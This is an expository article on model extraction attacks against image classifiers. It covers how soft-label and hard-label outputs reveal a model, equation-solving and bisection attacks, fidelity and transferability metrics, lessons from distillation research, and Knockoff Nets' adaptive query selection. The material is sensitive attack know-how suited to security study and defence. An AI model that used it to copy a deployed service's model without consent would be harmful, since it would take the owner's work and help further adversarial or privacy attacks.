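# Soft-label and hard-label model extraction attacks on image classifiers: what each one steals

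## How a classifier is copied through its answers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Companies often sell access to classifiers over the internet. A customer sends an image and gets a prediction back, while the model stays on the company's machines. A model extraction attack, or model stealing attack, copies the model using those predictions. The attacker sends many images, records each answer and trains a second model to answer the same way. The model under attack is called the target model (many papers say "victim"), and the copy is called the substitute model.

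*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to use the model without paying to build one. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy whose internals can be studied to prepare a further attack on the original. That attack may use adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them, or membership inference, which tests whether a given picture was in the training data.

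In a soft-label attack, the target answers each query with a vector of probabilities, one for each class. In a hard-label attack, it returns only the name of the top class. The owner of the service sets the form of the answer, called the output channel.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels and so come to 3,072 numbers each. A neural network passes the list through layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₖ of k classes into probabilities:

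pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Exponentiation makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The order of the classes does not change, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

Suppose a classifier has four classes and gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4, 3, 1 and −1. The prediction can reach the attacker in any of these forms:

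| Output channel | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Logits | cat 4, dog 3, fox 1, truck −1 |
| Full probabilities (soft label) | cat 0.702, dog 0.258, fox 0.035, truck 0.005 |
| Truncated probabilities (top 2) | cat 0.702, dog 0.258 |
| Label only (hard label) | cat |

Each row contains less information than the one above it. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Doubling every logit raises the cat's probability from 0.702 to 0.879, but the label is still "cat". *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same affine function of the image (a weighted sum of its pixels plus a constant) to all of them, doesn't change the label for any image.

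### The attack loop

In its simplest form an attack has two stages. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, describe them as querying the target with a set of images and then training a substitute, their "knockoff", on the resulting pairs of image and prediction. Other attacks go round again and use the half-trained substitute to work out what to send next. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, set out a cycle of this kind:

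1. Collect a small seed set of natural images and send it to the target.
2. Train the substitute on all the images and answers gathered so far.
3. Make new images out of the old ones.
4. Send the new images to the target, add them to the collection with their answers, and go back to step 2 until the query budget (the number of images the attacker may send) runs out.

Moshruba and Parsa ran four attacks through this cycle, all using only labels and differing only in step 3. Three changed the images along gradients calculated on the substitute, because the attacker can't access the target's gradients. The fourth randomly shifted the brightness of each colour channel up or down. The seed set had 100 images, ten per class. An attack that makes one new image from each existing one doubles the collection every round, so ten rounds bring it to 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 images, the whole budget.

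In step 2 the usual training loss is the cross-entropy,

−(y₁ log q₁ + y₂ log q₂ + … + yₖ log qₖ)

where y is the target's answer and q is the substitute's vector of probabilities for the same image. A soft label goes in as it stands. A hard label goes in as a one-hot vector, with 1 for the named class and 0 for the others, so that "cat" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). Nothing else in this basic loop has to change with the output channel.

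Labelling a training set is usually expensive, as Jagielski and Papernot (2020) point out in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’*, and the attacker saves mostly by having the target model do it. However, the service may charge for each query, and a customer who sends too many may attract notice. Some attackers therefore limit their queries by using methods from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner picks the examples to label, commonly those about which the current model is most uncertain.

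### The debt to knowledge distillation

Engineers also train one model on another's outputs for legitimate reasons. Knowledge distillation compresses a large "teacher" network into a smaller "student" that needs less computation to run. The engineer usually has the teacher's weights and training data, while an extraction attacker usually has neither and acts without the owner's consent. Orekondy and colleagues therefore treat distillation as a special case of their problem in which the attacker knows the task, the data and the teacher.

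Only some distillation methods can be used for model extraction. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, limits them to those in which the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, after the teacher has finished training. Someone outside the service cannot use a method that requires the student to match the teacher's internal layers.

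Temperature is a technique from distillation that works on soft labels. As Jagielski and colleagues define it, the trainer raises each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 2, the probabilities for the cat photograph become 0.523, 0.317, 0.117 and 0.043, so the unlikely classes count for more in training. An attacker with hard labels gains nothing from temperature, because raising 1 or 0 to the power 1/T leaves it unchanged.

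### Where the query images come from

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, an earlier survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), sorts query data into four kinds. For a target that recognises faces, original data are the photographs the owner trained it on. Problem-domain data are other photographs of faces, from a similar but not identical source. Non-problem-domain data are photographs of anything. Artificial data include random noise, the output of image generators, and images that an optimisation procedure builds without starting from a natural picture.

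Attackers are in the strongest position when they have the original data, but this is also the least realistic case. Anybody can download unrelated photographs. Artificial images have no fixed place in this ranking because their usefulness depends on how the attacker makes them. In the survey's example of problem-domain data, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by querying it with a separate, handmade set of digits.

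The boundaries between these kinds of data are unclear. If an experimenter trains the target on half of a dataset and queries it with the other half, the 2025 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues classifies the queries as original data, even though the target was not trained on them. It also classifies an attack as data-free if the attacker trains the substitute only on synthetic images, even if the generator was trained on real ones. Two attacks in the same category may therefore start with quite different data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

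### Measuring the copy

Let f(x) be the class that the target assigns to image x, g(x) the class that the substitute assigns, and y the true class. Over N test images, with #{…} standing for the number of images that meet a condition,

accuracy = #{i : g(xᵢ) = yᵢ} / N

fidelity = #{i : g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)} / N

Accuracy is the share of images that the substitute classifies correctly. Fidelity, or agreement, is the share on which the substitute and the target give the same class, even if that class is wrong.

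Suppose there are ten test images. The target misclassifies images 1 and 2, and the substitute misclassifies images 3 and 4, so both have an accuracy of 80%. The models disagree on these four images, because only one of them is right on each. They agree on the other six, so fidelity is 60%. If the substitute had instead misclassified images 1 and 2, with the same wrong classes as the target, its accuracy would still be 80% but its fidelity would be 100%.

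Accuracy and fidelity often move together, because many of the images on which two decent models agree are ones that both classify correctly. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a defence that alters the target's probabilities. At a strong setting, the defence lowered both the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its fidelity, which fell from 0.83 to 0.52.

An experimenter can measure fidelity on any images because it needs no true labels, but the result depends heavily on which images they choose. Moshruba and Parsa attacked an ordinary convolutional network for MNIST using Jacobian-based augmentation, a method that makes new queries near the substitute's decision boundary (the set of inputs at which its top class changes). The substitutes agreed with the target on 96.1% of test digits but on only 60.0% of random noise images.

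Transferability concerns the weak points of the two models. The attacker takes each test image xᵢ, makes an adversarial version x′ᵢ on the substitute, and sends that version to the target:

transferability = #{i : f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)} / N

In the targeted version of the measure, the attacker picks a wrong class tᵢ beforehand, and the example counts only if f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ. This is harder because the substitute must have the boundary in about the right place and the right class on the far side of it.

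High fidelity does not guarantee high transferability. In the same MNIST experiments, Jacobian-based augmentation gave a targeted transferability of 11.4%. Another attack, which steers each query toward a randomly chosen class, gave 50.3%, with only slightly higher fidelity on test digits (98.4%). Part of the gap in transferability may come from the test, since the second attack made its queries with the same kind and size of perturbation that Moshruba and Parsa used to measure transfer. Transferability is even harder to compare between papers. The 2025 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues found 12 papers that reported it, with maximum perturbations from 0.01 to 0.9, and larger perturbations generally fool a model more easily.

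Two copies with similar fidelity can still give different predictions for the same case. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, extracted substitutes from models of census records and made 5,000 variants at a time by switching off a few units at random. On an income prediction task, fidelity mostly stayed above 85%, yet even with few units switched off, they could find a variant that gave conflicting predictions for 8 to 10% of people. They also report that 20% to 100% of people got a conflicting prediction from at least one variant, but this range is weak evidence about any single copy because it pools 5,000 variants.

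### What the attacker is trying to get

Jagielski and colleagues define three goals, in rising order of difficulty. In task accuracy extraction, the attacker wants the copy's answer g(x) to match the true label y as often as possible on images from the target's task. The copy need not repeat the target's mistakes and may even be more accurate. In fidelity extraction, the attacker wants g(x) to match the target's answer f(x) as often as possible on some chosen distribution of images, including where the target is wrong. In functionally equivalent extraction, the copy must give the same output as the target on every possible input. Its weights can differ from the target's, because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

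An attacker whose goal is theft needs an accurate copy, while one doing reconnaissance needs a copy with high fidelity, meaning that it gives the same answers as the target. When the target mislabels an image, a copy cannot both label it correctly and match the target. Papernot and colleagues wanted to produce adversarial examples, and they state that their query method is meant to approximate the target's decision boundaries with few queries, not to maximise the substitute's accuracy. Accuracy alone therefore does not show how well their substitutes serve that purpose.

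Ordinary substitute training cannot produce a functionally equivalent copy. Jagielski and Papernot describe running the defender's own learning algorithm twice, as if the attacker knew the architecture, the optimiser and the exact training data. Random starting weights, the random order of the data and small irregularities in GPU arithmetic were enough to produce different models. For label-only attacks, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* uses a looser definition of functional equivalence, which requires the two classifiers to give the same label with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution. In the terms of Jagielski and colleagues, this is very high fidelity, and it leaves inputs outside that distribution untested.

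### How the field divides

The 2025 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues covers 97 papers on stealing the behaviour of models, 47 of them on image classifiers. Of those 47, 13 used only labels, 16 used only probabilities or logits, and 12 tried both. Five used explanations or gradients, such as heat maps of the regions that most influenced a prediction, and one did not specify which outputs it used. For their queries, three of the label-only papers used original data, one used problem-domain data, nine used unrelated images and two used synthetic images, with two papers counted twice because they used two kinds. The probability-only papers also span all four kinds of query data.

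The survey's main criticism is that few of these results are comparable. It sorts attacks into 24 settings by the four kinds of data, three kinds of output, and whether the two models share an architecture. A quarter of the settings have no published attack, and none has more than 11. The targets vary less, with 45 of the 47 papers attacking classifiers for CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST).

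An attacker's choice of query images is separate from whether the attack uses labels or probabilities. Copycat CNN, Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief all query with unrelated photographs, but the experiments with Copycat CNN used only labels. Among attacks that generate their images, DFME uses probabilities, DFMS-HL uses labels, and ES Attack has results for both. Jacobian-based augmentation is often listed as a soft-label attack, but it began as a label-only method. Papernot and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the index of the most probable class. Their method computes gradients on the substitute model, so it needs only labels from the target.

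| Attack | Query strategy | Output channels tested |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-based augmentation | Seed images, then altered copies near the substitute's decision boundary | Labels |
| Copycat CNN | Problem-domain and unrelated photographs | Labels |
| Knockoff Nets | Unrelated photographs | Full probabilities, truncated probabilities, labels |
| ActiveThief | Unrelated photographs, picked by active learning | Probabilities, labels |
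| DFME | Synthetic images on which target and substitute disagree | Probabilities |
| ES Attack | Synthetic images | Probabilities, labels |
| DFMS-HL | Synthetic images, spread evenly over the classes | Labels |

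## What a single answer reveals: probabilities compared with a label

A classifier with only two input features is enough to show exactly what an attacker can learn from probabilities and what from labels. Logistic regression is a simple classifier for two classes. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total into the probability of class 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

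The label is 1 if p is above 0.5, which happens when the total is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target has weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0.6. The attacker knows the formula but not these three numbers, and sends three queries:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Total (hidden from the attacker) | Probability of class 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6457 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2.6 | 0.9309 | 1 |
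| (0, 1) | −0.4 | 0.4013 | 0 |

### Recovering the classifier from probabilities

The attacker can reverse the formula by taking the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal the hidden total. At (0, 0) both weights drop out, so the log-odds are the bias, 0.6. At (1, 0) they are w₁ + b = 2.6, so w₁ = 2. At (0, 1) they are w₂ + b = −0.4, so w₂ = −1. If the service returns its probabilities at full precision, these values are exact, and the attacker can calculate the target's probability for any input.

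Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, call this an equation-solving attack, because each answer supplies one linear equation in the unknown weights. A classifier with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so the attack takes d + 1 queries, regardless of the size of the target's training set. The attacker can send them all at once, since none depends on an earlier answer. Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions for six datasets this way, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy gave the same class as its target on all the inputs they tested.

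### What labels leave undetermined

The labels for the same three queries are 1, 1 and 0. From these the attacker learns only that the decision boundary passes between (0, 0) and (0, 1). The attacker can find the crossing by bisection, which means querying the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, and repeating. Twenty queries shrink the interval from length 1 to less than a millionth, around x₂ = 0.6. Along the x₁ axis, the labels at 0 and 1 are the same, so the attacker queries (−1, 0), gets a 0, and needs another twenty queries to find the crossing at x₁ = −0.3. Two points determine a straight line, and the label at (0, 0) shows which side belongs to class 1. After 44 queries, the attacker knows the label of every input that isn't extremely close to the boundary.

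The weights are still unknown. The total is zero at both crossings, so −0.3w₁ + b = 0 and 0.6w₂ + b = 0. Any positive value of b solves these equations, with w₁ = b/0.3 and w₂ = −b/0.6. Setting b = 0.6 gives the target. Setting b = 1.2 gives w = (4, −2), a classifier that labels every input as the target does but gives probabilities of 0.7685, 0.9945 and 0.3100 for the three original queries. More labels cannot distinguish the two, so the attacker cannot recover the scale of the weights and therefore cannot know how confident the target is.

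An attacker who only wants the predicted classes does not need a copy that reproduces the original model's confidence, but some attackers do. Jagielski and colleagues point out that membership inference benefits from a copy that closely reproduces it.

Extracting a model from labels also takes more queries. To extract the same six classifiers from labels, Tramèr and colleagues used a line-search method that Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had developed for linear classifiers. It took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. Active learning took 827 queries on average and produced copies that matched their targets on more than 99% of tested inputs.

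### Rounded probabilities

Suppose the service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so the attacker sees 0.65, 0.93 and 0.40. The log-odds become 0.619, 2.587 and −0.405, and the estimate is w ≈ (1.97, −1.02) and b ≈ 0.62. The crossing on the first axis moves from −0.3 to about −0.315. Three rounded probabilities therefore locate the boundary less precisely than 44 labels do, but they still give a good estimate of the scale.

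Rounding causes more error in the log-odds when the target is confident. If the service returns 0.50, the true log-odds lie between −0.02 and 0.02. If it returns 0.99, they lie between 4.18 and 5.29, and a returned value of 1.00 sets no upper limit. An attacker can reduce the error by querying near the decision boundary, or by sending more queries than there are unknowns so that the errors partly cancel.

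Tramèr and colleagues tested the effect of rounding the returned probabilities on linear classifiers with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. At the time, the prediction service BigML already rounded to five decimals, while Amazon's returned 16 significant digits.

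### From two classes to many

With more than two classes, the softmax formula makes the ratio of any two probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits:

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

For the cat photograph with probabilities 0.702, 0.258, 0.035 and 0.005, ln(0.702 / 0.258) is 1.00, so the logit for "cat" is 1 higher than the logit for "dog". The probabilities thus determine each image's logits up to an added constant, which may differ between images. An attacker who only wants to reproduce the probabilities doesn't need the constant.

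In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so each log-ratio gives a linear equation in the differences between two classes' weights. One answer provides K − 1 such equations for K classes. In exact arithmetic, d + 1 suitable queries are again enough. Tramèr and colleagues instead used K(d + 1) queries and fitted the copy by minimising a training loss. In one test, they trained a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 features and ten classes on Amazon's service, then extracted it with 650 queries for seven cents. The copy matched the original on every tested input. Their best label-only method needed 100 times as many queries for about the same result.

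Equation solving is harder when the target has hidden layers, because the equations are no longer linear and the fitting procedure can settle on a wrong solution. Some of the weights also can't be determined from the outputs, even in principle. For example, in a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes no output.

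Labels determine only the decision regions. The region of class i is the set of images for which zᵢ is the highest logit. The cat photograph would get the same label if its logits were 4, −1, 1 and 3, with "truck" in second place instead of "dog". An attacker with probabilities sees the full ranking in one answer, while an attacker with only labels can find the second-place class only by altering the image until the label changes, which takes many queries.

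### Counting the information in one answer

A label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for two classes, 3.3 for ten and just under 10 for a thousand. It reaches this maximum only if the attacker considers every class equally likely beforehand. Bisection meets this condition because the boundary crossing is equally likely to lie in either half, so twenty queries of one bit each locate it to one part in 2²⁰. If the attacker is already 95% sure which of two labels will come back, the answer provides only 0.29 bits on average, which is why label-only attackers look for queries near the boundary.

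The most information that a vector of probabilities can carry depends on the number of digits. Ten probabilities with five decimals that add up to 1 can form roughly 2¹³¹ different vectors, so one answer can carry at most about 131 bits. Real answers carry much less, because a trained classifier usually gives nearly all the probability to one class.

Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, counted comparisons instead of bits. A hard label shows that the image is closer to the named class than to each of the others, which makes K − 1 comparisons. A soft label ranks all the classes and so gives K(K − 1)/2. For 100 classes the counts are 99 and 4,950. The labels also allow comparisons between images, such as which of two pictures is closer to "dog". Over n images, the totals are:

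- n(K − 1) + n²(1 − 1/K) comparisons from hard labels
- nK(K + n − 2)/2 comparisons from soft labels

The value of labels to a learner depends on the share of all possible comparisons they supply. With one image per class, soft labels supply about a quarter of the comparisons regardless of the number of classes, while the share from hard labels shrinks toward zero as classes are added. When images far outnumber classes, adding more images reduces both shares at the same rate. Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that soft labels are most useful when there are few images and many classes. Their count treats every comparison as separate, although many follow from others, and they were studying labels from human annotators. Even so, the result suggests that withholding probabilities hinders attackers with small query budgets the most.

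### How each kind of answer trains the substitute

An attacker who can't solve for the weights trains a substitute with the cross-entropy loss. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the gradient of this loss for each of the student's logits. At a temperature of 1 it is

qᵢ − pᵢ

where q is the substitute's probability and p the target's. With a hard label, p is the one-hot vector. Here is an example with three classes:

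| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute's probabilities | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Target's probabilities | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gradient with the soft label | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Gradient with the hard label | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.20 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient. Training on the soft label raises the logits for "cat" and "dog" and lowers the one for "fox". Training on the hard label lowers the logit for "dog" as well, even though the substitute already gives "dog" too little probability.

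The soft-label gradient reaches zero when the substitute's probabilities equal the target's, but the hard-label gradient reaches zero only if the substitute gives "cat" a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce. Training on labels therefore keeps raising the substitute's confidence until the attacker stops it or limits it in some other way. The final confidence depends on how long the attacker trains and reveals little about the target. Repeating the query doesn't help, because the target returns the same label every time, whether it gives "cat" a probability of 51% or 99%.

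Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels the substitute's probabilities, so the gap depends only on the target's answer. Added up over the classes, the absolute differences come to

2(1 − p₁)

where p₁ is the target's highest probability. In the example this is 2 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.8. For a target that is 99% sure, the gap is only 0.02, and soft and hard labels train the substitute in almost the same way.

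### Images that belong to no class

The formula helps explain why probabilities matter most when the attacker queries with unrelated images. A clear photograph of a cat may get a probability of 0.99, so the label leaves out very little. A photograph of a bridge belongs to none of the three classes, and the target might return 0.40 for cat and 0.35 and 0.25 for the other two, a gap of 1.2. A hard label would train the substitute to classify the bridge as a cat with certainty, while the soft label shows that the image lies near the boundaries between all three classes.

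Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, compared the two channels on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They gave the attacker as many queries as the target had training images, and varied how many of the queries came from the training set itself. The table gives the substitute's accuracy for three mixtures:

| Query images | Labels only | Full probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1% training images, the rest random noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
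| 1% training images, the rest photographs of house numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 10% training images, the rest random noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

When the attacker used only images from the training set, soft labels, hard labels and the true labels all gave nearly the same accuracy, so querying the target only saved the attacker the work of labelling. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) also found in *PRADA* that labels alone were enough to train an accurate substitute, though adversarial examples transferred better when the substitute was trained on probabilities.

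A classifier can give a confident answer even for an unrelated image. Shafran and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 target model assigned one class a probability above 90% on 59% of random noise images. When they raised the softmax temperature to 2, almost none passed that threshold.

### Confident targets

On easy tasks, a good classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one class for almost every image. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network gives one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse. These values show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are so close to zero that they barely affect the cross-entropy.

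Raising the temperature makes very small probabilities large enough to matter. At a temperature of 20, and before rescaling, 10⁻⁶ becomes 0.50 and 10⁻⁹ becomes 0.35, against about 1 for the correct digit. This works only if the service returns enough decimal places. If it returns five, both values are rounded to zero, and no temperature can recover them. A soft-label attacker therefore gets little more than a label when the target is very confident and the service rounds its answers.

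Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, express overconfidence as a mixture:

p = (1 − k) × (calibrated probabilities) + k × (one-hot label)

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. If the calibrated answer is 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and k, the weight on the top label, is 0.9, the student receives 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The calibrated probabilities then have only a tenth of their full weight in the loss.

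They trained students from 17 teachers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For two student designs, the teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in student accuracy, compared with 68% and 56% for the teacher's own accuracy. This correlation could have other causes. Their second experiment is more informative because they softened the teachers' probabilities with a temperature, which leaves a teacher's accuracy unchanged. In six pairs of similar networks, the students improved by only 0.13 to 0.99 percentage points. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) adds that an overconfident teacher's targets can remain too sharp even after softening.

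The same effect appears in text models. In *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data* (2019), a student model for classifying news articles reached 94.33% accuracy when trained on the soft predictions and internal states of a large language model, its teacher, and 93.17% with hard labels. The paper attributes the narrow gap to the teacher's almost one-hot predictions.

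### What distillation research adds

Distillation experiments offer more direct evidence of what secondary probabilities contain. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST, which made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the true labels alone, and 74 when also trained on the large network's soft labels. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. Once they had corrected its bias against the missing class, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits. Hard labels for the same images would include no 3s unless the large network made a mistake. An attacker can therefore use soft labels to learn something about classes missing from the query images.

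Soft labels also help when data are scarce. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on 3% of the training data and reached 57.0% accuracy with soft labels and 44.5% with hard ones. A model trained on all the data with hard labels reached 58.9%. But these hard labels came from the training data, whereas an extraction attacker gets the target model's top class, so the comparison doesn't measure exactly what an attacker loses when a service returns only labels.

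In *What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026), soft labels made students resemble their teachers internally as well as in their answers. The paper compared 20 teachers, 20 students and 20 networks that had the students' design but no teacher, all on CIFAR-100. It grouped the networks' internal activations into shared features and counted the overlap. Students had 170 features in common with their teachers, while the networks without a teacher had 96. Students also used about 60 features per image, close to the teachers' 59 and below the 71 of the networks without a teacher.

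Soft labels partly reflect which classes generally look alike. Kang and Kim averaged the teacher's probabilities for each true class and compared them with the mistakes of a network trained without a teacher. Leaving out the correct class, the correlation was 0.85. An attacker with some labelled images could therefore estimate these similarities without seeing any probabilities. It is less clear how much such averages help. Kang and Kim trained networks on their own confusion patterns and beat two other methods that work without a teacher. But *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) found that giving each image the average soft label of its class did no better than using hard labels, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the probabilities vary between images of the same class.

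Some of the information in soft labels is specific to the teacher that produced them. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had teachers memorise random labels, so that no general pattern could help a student guess them. In one experiment, a language model memorised 6,000 number sequences, each with one of 1,000 random classes. A student that saw soft labels for 80% of the sequences gave the right class for 65.2% of the rest, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. In smaller networks, setting the lowest probabilities to zero made students worse at predicting the labels they hadn't seen. The researchers also found that, in logistic regression, a student recovers the teacher's weights once it has about as many logits as there are weights, which is consistent with the equation-solving attack.

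Soft labels sometimes have only a small advantage. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025), linear classifiers learned from their own predictions, and soft labels reduced the error only slightly more than hard ones. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where probabilities reveal the scale of the weights but accuracy depends only on the boundary. The student's size also matters. In the experiments of *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024), small networks trained on soft labels were more accurate than those trained on hard labels, and the gain grew when the digits were harder to tell apart. An attacker whose substitute is much smaller than the target may therefore benefit more from probabilities.

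How soft the labels should be depends on the number of images per class. *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026) compared the softer labels from a half-trained teacher with labels from a fully trained one. The half-trained teacher's labels produced the better student when there was one synthetic image per class, but the fully trained teacher's labels did when there were 10 or 50.

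Soft labels can also pass on a teacher's failures. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113 and stopped some of them after they had memorised their examples but before they had learned the rule. Students trained on very soft labels, at a temperature of 10, copied these teachers closely and also failed on new sums. At a temperature of 0.1 the labels were almost one-hot, and with enough examples students could learn the rule and outperform their teachers. Fidelity and accuracy usually go together, but in this artificial task the labels that gave higher fidelity left less room for accuracy.

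## Querying with unrelated photographs: Knockoff Nets

Probabilities matter most when the attacker's images belong to none of the target's classes, and Knockoff Nets relies on such images. Orekondy and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. This attacker can't tell whether the service recognises birds or eye diseases, and so can't collect suitable pictures. The attack instead draws its queries from a large public collection of varied photographs.

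### The attack step by step

1. The attacker chooses a pool of images. One pool was ImageNet, a public set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Another was a sample of about 550,000 photographs from OpenImages, a collection gathered from the photo site Flickr.
2. The attacker selects images from the pool, either at random or adaptively, and sends them to the target.
3. The attacker stores each image with the probabilities that come back. These pairs form the transfer set.
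4. The attacker takes a network that someone has already trained on ImageNet and trains it further on the transfer set.

Step 4 uses the usual cross-entropy loss, weighted by the target's probabilities.

Random selection is simple and doesn't use the classifier's answers, but it can waste queries, for example by sending thousands of photographs of dogs to a bird classifier. The adaptive version uses the answers to estimate which parts of the pool are worth sending.

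### Adaptive selection

The images in the pool have their own labels, which need not correspond to the target's classes. Orekondy and colleagues arranged these labels in a tree. For ImageNet, they grouped the 1,000 categories by visual similarity into 30 clusters, giving a root, 30 branches and 1,000 leaves. To pick a query, the program starts at the root and chooses a branch at random, then a leaf on it. Each node z has a score H(z), and the softmax function turns the scores of sibling nodes into the probabilities π(z) of choosing each one.

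At first every leaf is equally likely. The program sends a few images from the chosen leaf (four in the experiments), turns the target's answers into a reward r, and updates the scores along the path with the gradient-bandit rule:

H(z) ← H(z) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z)) for the chosen node

H(z′) ← H(z′) − α(r − r̄)π(z′) for each sibling

Here r̄ is the average reward over recent steps, and the step size α is 1 divided by the number of times the program has chosen the node. The paper prints a plus sign in the second line, but the standard algorithm has a minus, so that a good reward raises the chosen node and lowers its siblings.

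Suppose three branches, for birds, dogs and vehicles, each have a score of 0, and so a probability of one third. The program picks birds for the first time and earns a reward of 0.8, while the recent average reward is 0.5. The score for birds rises by 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, and the other two fall by 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. Birds now have a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each.

The reward can combine three quantities:

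- **Certainty** is the margin p₁ − p₂ between the target's two highest probabilities. A wide margin suggests that the image resembles the target's training data.
- **Diversity** is the sum over the classes of max(0, pₖ − p̄ₖ), where p̄ₖ is the average probability of class k in recent answers. It discourages the program from querying for one class over and over.
- **Loss** is the cross-entropy between the target's answer and the substitute's current prediction. It favours images on which the copy is still poor.

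Orekondy and colleagues rescaled each reward to lie between 0 and 1 before adding them. The certainty reward reverses active learning's usual preference for uncertain examples. In a pool of mostly irrelevant photographs, the target is often uncertain because the image has nothing to do with its task. The attack did worse when the researchers rewarded uncertainty instead.

### The same rewards with labels only

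All three rewards take the target's probabilities as input. If the service returns only labels, the attacker can convert each label to a one-hot vector, but the rewards then behave differently.

Take a target that recognises cats, dogs and foxes. It gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and a photograph of a bridge 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Recent answers have averaged 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and recent labels have come in the same proportions. The substitute gives the cat 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and already matches the target on the bridge. Before rescaling, the rewards are:

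| Reward | Cat, with probabilities | Bridge, with probabilities | Cat, label only | Bridge, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.82 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Diversity | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Loss | 0.41 | 1.08 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The certainty margin of a one-hot vector is always 1 − 0 = 1, so the reward equals its recent average, r − r̄ is zero, and no score in the tree changes. A program that uses certainty alone therefore keeps choosing every leaf with equal probability, however many queries it sends.

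With hard labels, the diversity reward becomes 1 minus the share of recent answers that named the same class. If 10% of recent answers were "fox" and 60% were "cat", an image labelled "fox" would earn 0.90 and one labelled "cat" would earn 0.40. The program can therefore still look for neglected classes, but a photograph of a bridge labelled "cat" earns the same reward as a photograph of a cat.

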